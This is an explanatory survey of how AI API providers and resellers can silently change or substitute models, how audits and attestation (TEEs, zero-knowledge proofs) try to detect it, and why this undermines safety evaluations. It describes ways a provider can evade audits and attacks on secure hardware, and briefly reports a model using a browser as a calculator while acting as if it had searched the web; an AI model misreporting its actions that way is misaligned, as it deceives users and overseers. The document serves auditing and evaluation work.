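An auditor whose query is diverted must also recognise the diversion, even though the answer arrives in the usual format and usually makes sense. A single diverted answer would be enough only if the substitute always left an unmistakable mark, and in practice genuine answers sometimes look odd too. Suppose a test flags 1% of genuine answers and every diverted one. With e = 0.0003, the share of answers flagged rises from 1% to 1.03%. Even if the auditor knew the 1% exactly, detecting this rise 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate would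 take about 1.2 million queries.

The number of queries needed grows with 1/e if the mark is unmistakable and with 1/e² if it is not, as *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also finds. In the second case, if the diverted share e falls to a tenth, the audit needs a hundred times as many queries. The same applies to the MMD, because diluting the substitute multiplies the distance by e². The distance of 0.18 in the yes-or-no example shrinks to 0.0018 if the provider diverts 10% of requests, and to 0.000000016 if it diverts 0.03%.

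Substitution is harder to detect for some models than for others. In tests on 17 endpoints, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that single answers from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were not distinctive enough for another model's answers to stand out among them. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, gives an idea of what is feasible for closed models. With one round of queries, it detected a comparable substitute 95% of the time only when the diverted share reached 34% for Claude Opus and 75% for Claude Sonnet. A second round lowered these shares to 23% and 55%, which are still hundreds of times larger than 0.03%.

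### Providers that try to pass the test

The calculations so far assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues examined cases where it does not. A provider that recognises a test can answer it with the advertised model and give everyone else a cheaper one. It can also mix the two models, or return less information with each answer. Cai and colleagues tested mixing on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 8-bit versions supplied 20% of the answers, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

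Cai and colleagues found that log-probabilities gave a much stronger signal of substitution than text, but a provider can stop returning log-probabilities. They concluded that software-only audits are unreliable against a determined provider and recommended secure hardware that can prove which model is running.

The rank test and API-TAIL are harder for a provider to recognise because they use ordinary prompts and send each only once. This removes the most obvious sign of a test, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

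A failed audit is therefore more informative than a passed one. A failure means that something differs from the reference, whether or not the provider was trying to hide it, but a changed service can still pass if the change is too small or too rare to notice, or if the provider spots the test. The cheap methods work well for many of the changes described so far, which were bugs, announced upgrades or savings that nobody took much trouble to disguise. An auditor may need permission if the provider's terms restrict benchmarking.

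### An audit of unofficial resellers

Companies that sell access to other people's models without authorisation have a more obvious temptation to substitute. Many researchers use these resellers because the official API is expensive or unavailable in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

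Zhang and colleagues examined three of the resellers between September and December 2025. Each claimed to offer the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 endpoints. The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a program that sends prepared questions and looks up the answers in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed this fingerprint check because their answers matched a different model better than the advertised one. Three more matched the advertised model, but poorly.

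Errors in the method could explain only a small part of this. On six endpoints whose models Zhang and colleagues knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged those serving the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one in 24 such endpoints. However, the error rate may be higher for resellers that run the genuine model with their own system prompt or settings.

The fingerprints are better evidence that something differed than evidence of which model was running. The fingerprints of two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but these versions scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A model with nine billion parameters is unlikely to come that close. Zhang and colleagues measured 3.3% on the same competition for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size. A fingerprint program can only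 match against models in its database, so the closest match may be wrong.

The fingerprint check also missed one of the largest losses in quality. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API. The versions that the three resellers sold under the same name scored about 37%, although all three had passed the fingerprint check for this model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have run the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

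Across the 24 endpoints, price had no measurable relationship with the loss in accuracy, though a weak one could be missed in a sample this small.

These resellers, not the model developers, ran the endpoints that failed, and the endpoints were compared with the official APIs of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The 45.83% is therefore not an estimate of how often developers substitute models. It also does not cover the other 14 resellers, which Zhang and colleagues did not test in this way.

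A detected difference does not show its cause or anyone's intent. A reseller's endpoint may fail a test because the owner swapped the model to save money, because a supplier further up the chain did so without telling the owner, or because someone set a parameter wrongly. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint's fingerprint matches a model other than the one on sale, but they state that the term does not establish what the operator intended. An investigator would need records from inside the company to determine that.

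The log-probability study comes closer to testing developers themselves. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes across 19 OpenAI endpoints and one change across 14 xAI endpoints. They used a high threshold, so they would have missed small changes, and because their only prompt was the letter "x", they could not have detected requests being diverted to another model based on their topic.

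## Proving which system answered

A customer who logs the `model` field of every reply records only what the provider stated. The provider's software fills in that field and could put `claude-opus-4-8` on text from any model. Abraham and Bucknall call the field "provider-asserted". They examined nine providers and found no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind a reply match its identifier. Statistical audits catch some false identifiers, but a determined provider can evade them. Stronger checks need attestation, cryptographic evidence of which software or weights produced an answer.

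### Receipts and hashes

A signed receipt is slightly stronger evidence than an identifier alone. *AEX* (2026) proposes extending existing APIs to sign a short code computed from the request together with one computed from the complete answer. An unauthorised reseller that swapped in a small open model could not produce OpenAI's signature for the answer. But a receipt from OpenAI itself would not prove which weights OpenAI had used or that it had added no hidden prompt, as *AEX* acknowledges. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

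Content hashes identify the model more precisely. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single weight changes the string. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by such a hash and keeps old versions available. According to Replicate's API reference, each model has a `latest_version`, the one most recently uploaded. If a customer requests a hash instead of the latest version, the host therefore cannot substitute a different file without breaking the match between hash and file.

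A model's hash does not prove which model answered to a customer who sees only the API. The hash describes a file, and the customer receives it as text from the same company that sends the answer. A server could load an 8-bit copy of a model and still return the hash of the 16-bit original. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-identical to the tested one, but that is too strong for this customer, who has to trust the host to load the right file.

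### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter with ordinary software. It can also report what it has loaded. Cai and colleagues describe how to serve a language model this way, with an Intel or AMD processor running a protected virtual machine and a recent Nvidia GPU doing the model's arithmetic over a secure link. The machine starts in five steps:

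1. The processor computes a hash of the operating system's core, its first start-up files and its start-up settings. This hash is called the measurement.
2. A program among those start-up files checks the disk, which extends the guarantee to the inference program stored there.
3. The inference program hashes the model's weights and checks that the result matches the hash for that model's name.
4. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys that identify it to customers.
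5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that the chip maker vouches for.

The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the measurement matches the published inference program. It also checks that the connection uses the key created inside the TEE. Without this last check, the provider could show a valid report from one machine and answer from another.

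The inference program has to be open source, because otherwise the customer has nothing to compare the measurement with. The weights can stay private. Anyone can compute the right hash for an open-weight model, but for a closed model, customers can check only that the same name always leads to the same hash.

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead by serving Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without a TEE. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, about 3%, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%. The 64-request test is closer to a commercial service, but the largest models run on many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and neither test measured the overhead of protecting that traffic.

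Customers of the big providers cannot yet get such reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology but do not offer it through their model APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service. It rates the technique "near-term" and estimates that providers could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years.

### Proofs of the computation

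Anyone who has the weights can check an answer by running the model again. According to *DiFR* (2025), a single re-run should match exactly if both sides use the same type of chip and the same batch-invariant software. If the chips or software differ, the checker has to allow for some numerical noise, which *TAO* (2025) does by setting an error limit for each operation in the model. *VeriLLM* (2025) estimates that checking takes about 1% of the compute used for inference, because a checker who already has the answer can process its tokens in parallel. Customers of a closed model can't run this check themselves because they have neither the weights nor the hidden prompt.

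To use a zero-knowledge proof, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that the committed weights produced a given output, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a leading scheme of this kind. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as protection against routing services that secretly substitute models and attackers who tamper with answers. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) describes it as a prototype. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compares it with a competing system. FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.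 A proof is 18.8 megabytes, and one H100 GPU proves about 111 tokens a second, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. Song puts the proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to read in the text.

FlashProve avoids numerical noise by replacing the model with a version that computes in whole numbers, where the order of additions does not matter. On two sets of texts, this version's most probable token differed from the original 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A provider that serves the original will therefore sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer.

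By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most probable continuation of a text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

Solberg's Sable proves whole replies, including the sampling and the point where the model stopped. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing its tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Sable computes with whole numbers, and its top token matched that of the original Qwen2.5-32B at only 86.3% of positions. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to leak a closed model, so Sable suits open-weight models.

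FlashProve-Next keeps the provider's ordinary arithmetic and allows each operation a fixed rounding error. To save time, it checks only a random sample of the computation, so it can miss errors just as an audit can miss diverted requests. If half the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, small enough to deter even a provider that retries an enormous number of times. But half is the default threshold, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth multiplies the work of producing a proof by about 6.6. The prototype already needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

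| Evidence | What it establishes | Whom the customer still has to trust | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model identifier | What the provider stated | The provider | None |
| Signed receipt | Who vouched for this answer to this request | The provider | One signature per answer |
| Content hash | Which files a name refers to | The host, to load those files | One hash per version |
| TEE report | Which software and weights the machine loaded | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | 3% to 15% of output speed |
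| Zero-knowledge proof | That the committed model produced the tokens checked | Nobody, apart from the cryptography and the checking software | Tens of times the cost of inference |

### Same weights, different prompt

Suppose a provider attests the weights of a model that answers questions about medicines. In June, a laboratory asks the service 500 questions and is satisfied with the answers. The system prompt tells the model to recommend a pharmacist whenever a dose is uncertain, and a safety classifier blocks questions about lethal doses. In July, the provider deletes the sentence about pharmacists to make answers shorter. It also loosens the classifier, which had been blocking too many questions from nurses.

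The provider has not touched the weights, so their hash is the same and every certificate still passes. It still guarantees that:

- the model has not become a smaller, older or retrained one
- the provider has not rounded the stored weights to fewer bits
- the tested and current services use the same weights, if the laboratory recorded the hash in June

The certificate does not cover:

- whether the model still receives the instruction to recommend a pharmacist
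- which questions the classifier blocks, and what users get instead
- whether the 500 answers from June still describe the service

The model computes an answer y = F(W, s, x, r) from the weights W, the system prompt s, the question x and the random numbers r used for sampling. A classifier then decides whether the user receives y. The certificate fixes only W. Claude Code would have passed such a check in April 2026, when an instruction to be brief made it worse, because the instruction changed only s. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap in existing zero-knowledge systems for language models, which prove the model's computation but leave out the rest of the pipeline.

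A certificate for the whole served system would have to bind all of the following to one request and one answer:

- the weights and their number format
- the inference software, including the tokenizer
- the system prompt and any other text the provider adds
- the safety classifiers, their thresholds and what happens when they flag something
- the sampling rule
- the routing rule and every model it can choose
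- a fresh random number from the customer, so that the provider cannot reuse an old answer

The attestation must also cover the routing rule, even if the provider attests every model separately. Otherwise the provider could send more questions to a weaker model while each answer still came with a valid certificate.

Researchers have built or designed many of these parts. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs a single hash that covers the system prompt, the inputs, the model and the output. It also attests the verdict of a second model that checks the output for leaks of private information. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) runs a public safety filter inside a TEE around a developer's private agent. Users can verify that the filter screened their answer, though the developer can change the agent behind the filter.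 FlashProve-Next commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule together. Its first version leaves out external classifiers, which would need separate commitments.

### Secrecy, trust and speed

Providers have reasons to keep system prompts and classifiers secret, since competitors could copy them and attackers could study them for weaknesses. A commitment can show that a prompt has stayed the same without revealing it. The provider picks a long random number u and publishes

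`C = H(s, u)`

where H is a hash function and s is the system prompt. Each certificate then includes evidence, from a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof, that the prompt in use matches C. The customer sees the same C every day and knows that the prompt is unchanged. The random number stops outsiders from hashing likely prompts until one matches. The provider can also give s and u to an evaluator in confidence, and the evaluator can recompute C to confirm that this is the prompt customers get.

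A new C shows that the prompt has changed, but not whether the provider removed a comma or a safety rule. To find out which, customers need a description of the change or an evaluator who has seen both versions.

Trust in the hardware is harder to defend. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker places a device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the fact that current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Attackers who extracted a key used to sign reports could forge those reports. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist such attacks better, because someone has to install the device by hand.

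That is a good reply if the attacker is an outsider, but the provider's own guards do little for a customer who suspects the provider. Renting machines from a separate cloud company gives better protection, since the two companies would have to cooperate in an attack. Song adds that TEE attestation does not cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. A provider that serves one model on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, could therefore attest only some of its answers.

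Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the hardware problem but are too slow to generate for every answer. A provider could prove a small random sample, chosen by customers or an auditor after the answers have gone out, so that it could not know in advance which answers would be checked. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as inference, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 5% to the total computation. As with audit queries, if the provider diverted 1% of answers, a sample of about 300 would very probably include a diverted one, which the provider could not prove. This works only if honest answers always pass, so the provider would have to serve the same whole-number model that it proves, or use a proof scheme that tolerates rounding.

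Faster proofs can reveal part of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an answer from Llama 2 7B. However, the newer method's proof includes some of the model's weights, which a closed provider would not want to disclose.

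A more practical difficulty is that legitimate changes are frequent, and any update to the router, classifiers or sampling logic would alter a single hash of the whole served system. A customer's program that accepted only one hash would stop working after a harmless bug fix, but accepting every new hash would make the check useless.

Publishing a separate hash for each component in a dated public log would let customers choose which changes to accept. A hospital, for example, could accept new router software automatically but pause its drug checker whenever the hash of the system prompt or a classifier changed.

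Some commitments also support only a limited number of proofs. FlashProve's can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, which a popular service could use up quickly. The provider would then have to publish a new commitment and prove that it contains the same weights. Without that proof, customers could not tell whether the provider had renewed the commitment or changed the model. Song designed FlashProve-Next's commitment to support any number of proofs.

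## What silent changes do to safety evaluation

Few people who use a model test it for safety themselves. A developer, a government institute or a university laboratory runs the tests and publishes the results under the model's name, and readers apply them to whatever system answers under that name today. No large provider yet attests which model produced an answer, so readers have to trust that the system answering is the one that was tested.

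### From a test to a user

An evaluation supports a conclusion about users in three steps:

1. The evaluators tested system S and found that it had some property, such as refusing 95% of requests for help with a crime.
2. Users of the service get S.
3. Users therefore get a system with that property.

Many criticisms of safety tests concern the test itself, for example whether the questions were hard enough. Silent changes don't affect the test, but they undermine the inference from the tested system to the one in use. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, call a safety claim "bound" if the identifier leads to one configuration throughout the period, region and group of users that the claim covers, and "unbound" otherwise. An unbound claim may still be true of the system that the evaluators tested, but readers cannot tell whether it applies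 to the one they are using.

A system that is behaviourally compatible with S would serve users as well as S itself, provided that the criteria for compatibility include the property the evaluators measured. Moving S to another data centre is therefore harmless. But outsiders cannot judge compatibility if they don't know that anything has changed.

Suppose one laboratory reports that a model refused 95% of harmful requests, and a second laboratory measures 80% three months later. Normally, either somebody made a mistake or the two methods differed. With a hosted model, the system may also have changed in between, and neither laboratory can rule this out. An auditor who tests a model before its release has a similar problem, because they need to know that the public gets the same system and when it changes. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that without this information, the auditor can only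 repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every answer as coming from an uncertified system.

Investigators face the same difficulty after an incident. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

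### Which component earned the score?

A safety score describes the whole served system, so a change to any component, most obviously the weights, can make it out of date. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows, by proof and by experiment, that testing a model's visible answers cannot reliably establish whether it will stay aligned after an update. Evaluators therefore have reason to test the updated model itself, however well the old one did.

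The system prompt can matter a great deal even when the weights stay fixed. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. They separated two reasons why a model might refuse more often. It might have become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or simply more inclined to refuse everything. If H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses and F the share of safe ones, the two quantities are

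`d′ = z(H) − z(F)` and `c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]`

where z converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater tendency to refuse.

Changing the system prompt mostly moved c, the threshold for refusing. It averaged 0.553 under prompts that put direct answers first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it shifted in the same direction in all 13 models. For a model with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.4, switching from the first kind of prompt to the second would raise the share of unsafe requests it refuses from 74% to 82%, and the share of safe ones from 4% to 7%. A provider that made the opposite edit to reduce annoying refusals would let 26% of unsafe requests through instead of 18%, without changing the weights. Some of the additional replies would be harmless, since Gupta and Tanwisuth count a clarifying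 question as a non-refusal. There is also less evidence for the three commercial models, which they tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

A model's safety score sometimes measures only the API's moderation filter. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) sent 2,680 attack prompts to each of 14 models and scored the replies from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because moderation in the API blocked every prompt before it reached the model. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same two companies, scored 0.57 and 0.89 on their own behaviour. The perfect scores therefore don't show how GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would respond if the provider loosened the filter.

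Most tests don't separate refusals by the model from blocks by the service's filter. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gave 200 prompts to each of 16 models and counted the cases in which the service returned no text from the model. These made up 9.5% of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, 3% for versions of Claude Opus 4.6, and none for the open-weight models. An evaluator who records only "refused" cannot later work out how much of the score depended on the service's filter.

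A new model can also break an unchanged classifier. Some safety classifiers read embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted these numbers by an amount equivalent to rotating them by about one degree. The chance that the classifier ranked a harmful text above a harmless one fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, so a provider watching the confidence scores might miss the failure. The shift was artificial, and real updates may cause it less often, but a provider that replaces the model and keeps the classifier has to test the two together.

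Routing, fallbacks and the use of several hosts may send the evaluator and the user to different systems on the same day. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that a host may even have fine-tuned the model it serves.

Future models may make the second step even harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes models that keep learning from their users. Developers currently freeze a model's weights before testing and releasing it. If the weights kept changing in use, the evaluators' S would be out of date as soon as people started using the model.

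### Failures too rare to affect a score

An average score may hide the most dangerous changes. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 2,000 questions concern a particular toxin. If the provider loosens a classifier and the service goes from refusing all ten to answering them all, the overall score falls by only half a percentage point.

Evaluators may not see rarer failures. Suppose an update raises the rate of some dangerous failure from one in 100,000 requests to one in 10,000. An evaluator who tests 1,000 typical requests after the update has a 90% chance of seeing no failure and reporting the same perfect score as before. At ten million such requests a day, failures would rise from about 100 a day to about 1,000. If n independent tests produce no failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is three in 1,000 after 1,000 tests.

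Evaluators make rare failures easier to find by choosing requests that are especially likely to cause them, but this can also tie the result more closely to one configuration. For example, a request tuned to get past last month's classifier may be a poor test of this month's.

Even a developer with access to its own traffic has trouble with rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI tried on its GPT-5 series. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and replaced the last answer with one from the new model. Automatic graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these new answers, then in real traffic after the release.

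The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live service. When they re-ran GPT-5.4 on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates still differed from those in production. Without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI's tests differed measurably from what its users got, even though the company had the weights, the conversations and the engineers who built the service.

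Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

### The missing chain of custody

A chain of custody for a model is a checkable link from a published evaluation to the system that now answers users. The term comes from criminal cases, where it means the record showing that the object in court is the one the police collected. In their Silent Updates Scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall looked for such links at seven hosts and nine developers with their own APIs.

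The Scorecard has 29 questions for developers, about matters such as version names, retirement policies and safety reports. One person scored all the answers from public documents and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a quotation and its source. The second author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies. This is weaker than having two people score independently, and some of the finer distinctions might have come out differently. The zeros are more reliable because a single counterexample would refute each of them, and Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

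Seven of the nine developers give quantitative safety results, and six compare the safety of successive versions. But only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit for doing so. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. For some dangerous capabilities, however, it reports the highest score among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. That score is a useful cautious upper estimate of what the model could do, but it may not be the released model's own score.

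None of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to match an API response to the evaluation of the system that produced it, and none ties its content policy to a model version. Of the seven that also run a chatbot, none discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses, so the results of API tests may not apply to chatbot users.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety scores by category for several variants, under names such as `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. API customers can request a dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card does not identify which snapshot produced its scores. An auditor who tests `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and gets a worse result than the card reports therefore cannot tell whether the card was wrong or the auditor tested a different version of the model.

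The Scorecard measures what outsiders can check, so a low score does not mean that a company tests badly or deceives anyone. Meta's score was the lowest, perhaps partly because its API was open only to selected users for some of the study.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches the same conclusion from the documentation of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None met its full criterion for a chain of custody. The documents did not consistently give the version of the evaluated model, a version identifier visible to API users, and an account of which changes would lead to a new evaluation or narrow the old claims. The two samples presumably overlap, since there are few large providers.

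The ICML paper adds four small experiments on live services. The first covers answers that steer the user somewhere safer without refusing, which a test that counts only refusals would misclassify. The second found differences between endpoints that serve DeepSeek V3, and the third found differences between languages within a single deployment. The fourth repeated requests over 30 days, with settings meant to remove randomness, and found variation over time. The experimenters could not attribute the variation to a particular cause in any of the experiments, because nothing public tied the service to a specific evaluated version.

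Some OpenAI API replies contain a `system_fingerprint`, which might have helped reveal silent changes because the documentation describes it as identifying the server configuration. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints from six model names, always sending the same prompt from the same account. Every name produced many different values. Even the steadiest, the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, returned 37, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of replies.

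These figures show that an evaluator cannot use the fingerprint to identify the tested system. The fingerprint will usually differ on the next visit, and the evaluator will learn almost nothing from the difference. A new fingerprint does not show that the answers changed, since new hardware or serving software might also produce one. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not include it.

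### One Gemini name, two routes

In June 2026, a single researcher measured how much a safety result can depend on the route used to reach a model. The researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` through Google's own API and through the marketplace OpenRouter, at the same time and with the same settings. Eleven models from different developers judged the answers. By their median verdict, the model complied harmfully with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent through Google.

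An evaluator who had tested only Google's API would have understated the rate for OpenRouter's customers almost fivefold. Almost all of the difference came from requests of medium severity. Both routes refused nearly all of the 14 most dangerous requests, so an evaluator who tested only those would have concluded that the routes were about equally safe.

A stricter measure counted an answer as harmful only if it contained an explicit tag of acceptance. Most answers from Google's API had no tag, so this measure is unreliable for comparing the two routes, but it works better for tracking OpenRouter over time. On five occasions over twelve days, the tagged share on OpenRouter was 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19%, while the service kept reporting the same dated identifier, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219`. With 100 requests, chance would typically move a result of 57% by about ten points in either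 direction, so it cannot plausibly explain a fall to 19%.

The researcher also ran two batches through OpenRouter at the same time. They gave almost the same result, so the method did not create a difference by itself. Turning off the content filters that Google lets customers adjust had almost no effect. The researcher then tested separately the two Google services that OpenRouter uses for this model. Under the strict measure, one complied with 27 of the 100 requests and the other with 2, although both returned the same dated identifier. Some of the decline over twelve days could therefore come from a change in the proportion of requests that OpenRouter sent to each service.

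One author tested one alias through one router, so the result shows that such a gap can exist, not how common it is. The setup pressured the model to comply, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. Individual results were also noisy. When the researcher repeated the test three days later, OpenRouter's total was again 57, but 36 of the 100 decisions had changed. The cause of the gap is unknown. The services might use different weights, hidden instructions or settings, and OpenRouter might not forward requests exactly as it receives them. Evaluators should still record the route as well, because the model's name and date are not enough.

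### Tested variants and released models

The second step can fail before a model has any users, if the developer submits one version for testing and releases another. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high position on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta's entry came second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Users of the public version soon noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the entry's answers.

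LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta had customised the entry to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version and changed its rules. AiNews reported that the public version then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had used the correct name. But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the model people could download.

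*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that this was part of a wider practice. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and the leaderboard's rules did not guarantee that a ranked version matched the public API. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

Testing many variants and publishing the best result inflates the score even if the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true value plus chance error, and the highest of several scores probably has an error in its favor. If 27 equally good variants each had a typical error of ten points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models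 ranked between them.

Chatbot Arena measures popularity rather than safety, but a safety score can also describe a model other than the one released when a developer tests several candidates and then adjusts the winner before release. Some tests of unreleased variants are deliberate and useful. For example, a developer might remove a model's safeguards to find out the worst it could do if somebody got around them. The result is informative as long as readers know which variant it describes.

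### How Inspect records a fallback

A safety fallback puts two models behind one request, so evaluators have to decide which one they are measuring. The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a tool that many evaluators use to run tests. The institute's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect handles a request when the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude 5 models block it.

By default, Inspect treats a blocked request as an ordinary answer. An agent that receives one usually stops, and the task typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. If the evaluator turns on `fallback_models`, a second model takes over, and Inspect records which model the evaluator requested and which one answered, including on later turns that go straight to the second model. The `fail_on_refusal` setting instead turns the block into an error, which distinguishes it from a failed attempt.

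Suppose an evaluator gives Claude Fable 5 100 cybersecurity tasks. The classifiers block 30, Fable solves 56 of the other 70, and Opus 4.8 could solve 15 of the blocked ones.

| Setting | What happens to the 30 blocked tasks | Score | What the score describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | They score zero | 56% | The service for a customer who has not permitted a fallback |
| `fallback_models` | Opus 4.8 attempts them | 71% | The service for a customer who has |
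| `fail_on_refusal` | They end in errors, and the evaluator leaves them out | 80% | Fable 5 on the tasks that its classifiers allow |

None of these scores shows what Fable could do on all 100 tasks without its classifiers, which an evaluator worried about stolen weights would want to know. The default score is the easiest to misread because it could rise sharply if Anthropic narrowed its cybersecurity classifier, as it did with the biology classifier in August 2026. A reader might then conclude that the model had become more dangerous, although its weights had not changed.

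Inspect can record a fallback only because Anthropic's API reports it. On other companies' clouds, Inspect ignores the fallback setting and shows a warning. Even on Anthropic's own service, when a fallback model answers, the API does not report why the classifiers blocked the first model, so the evaluator cannot tell biology blocks from cybersecurity blocks.

### Developers re-test, and updates often help

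A developer could reply that outsiders worry too much about stale results, because its own staff test each new version before release and many updates are meant to make the service safer. When a company discovers a new way around its safeguards, users are better off if it changes the classifier the next day than if it keeps the system that the evaluators tested.

Evidence supports both parts of this reply. Six of the nine developers in the Scorecard document new safety evaluations for major releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, OpenAI's simulations were right 84% of the time about whether the rate would rise or fall.

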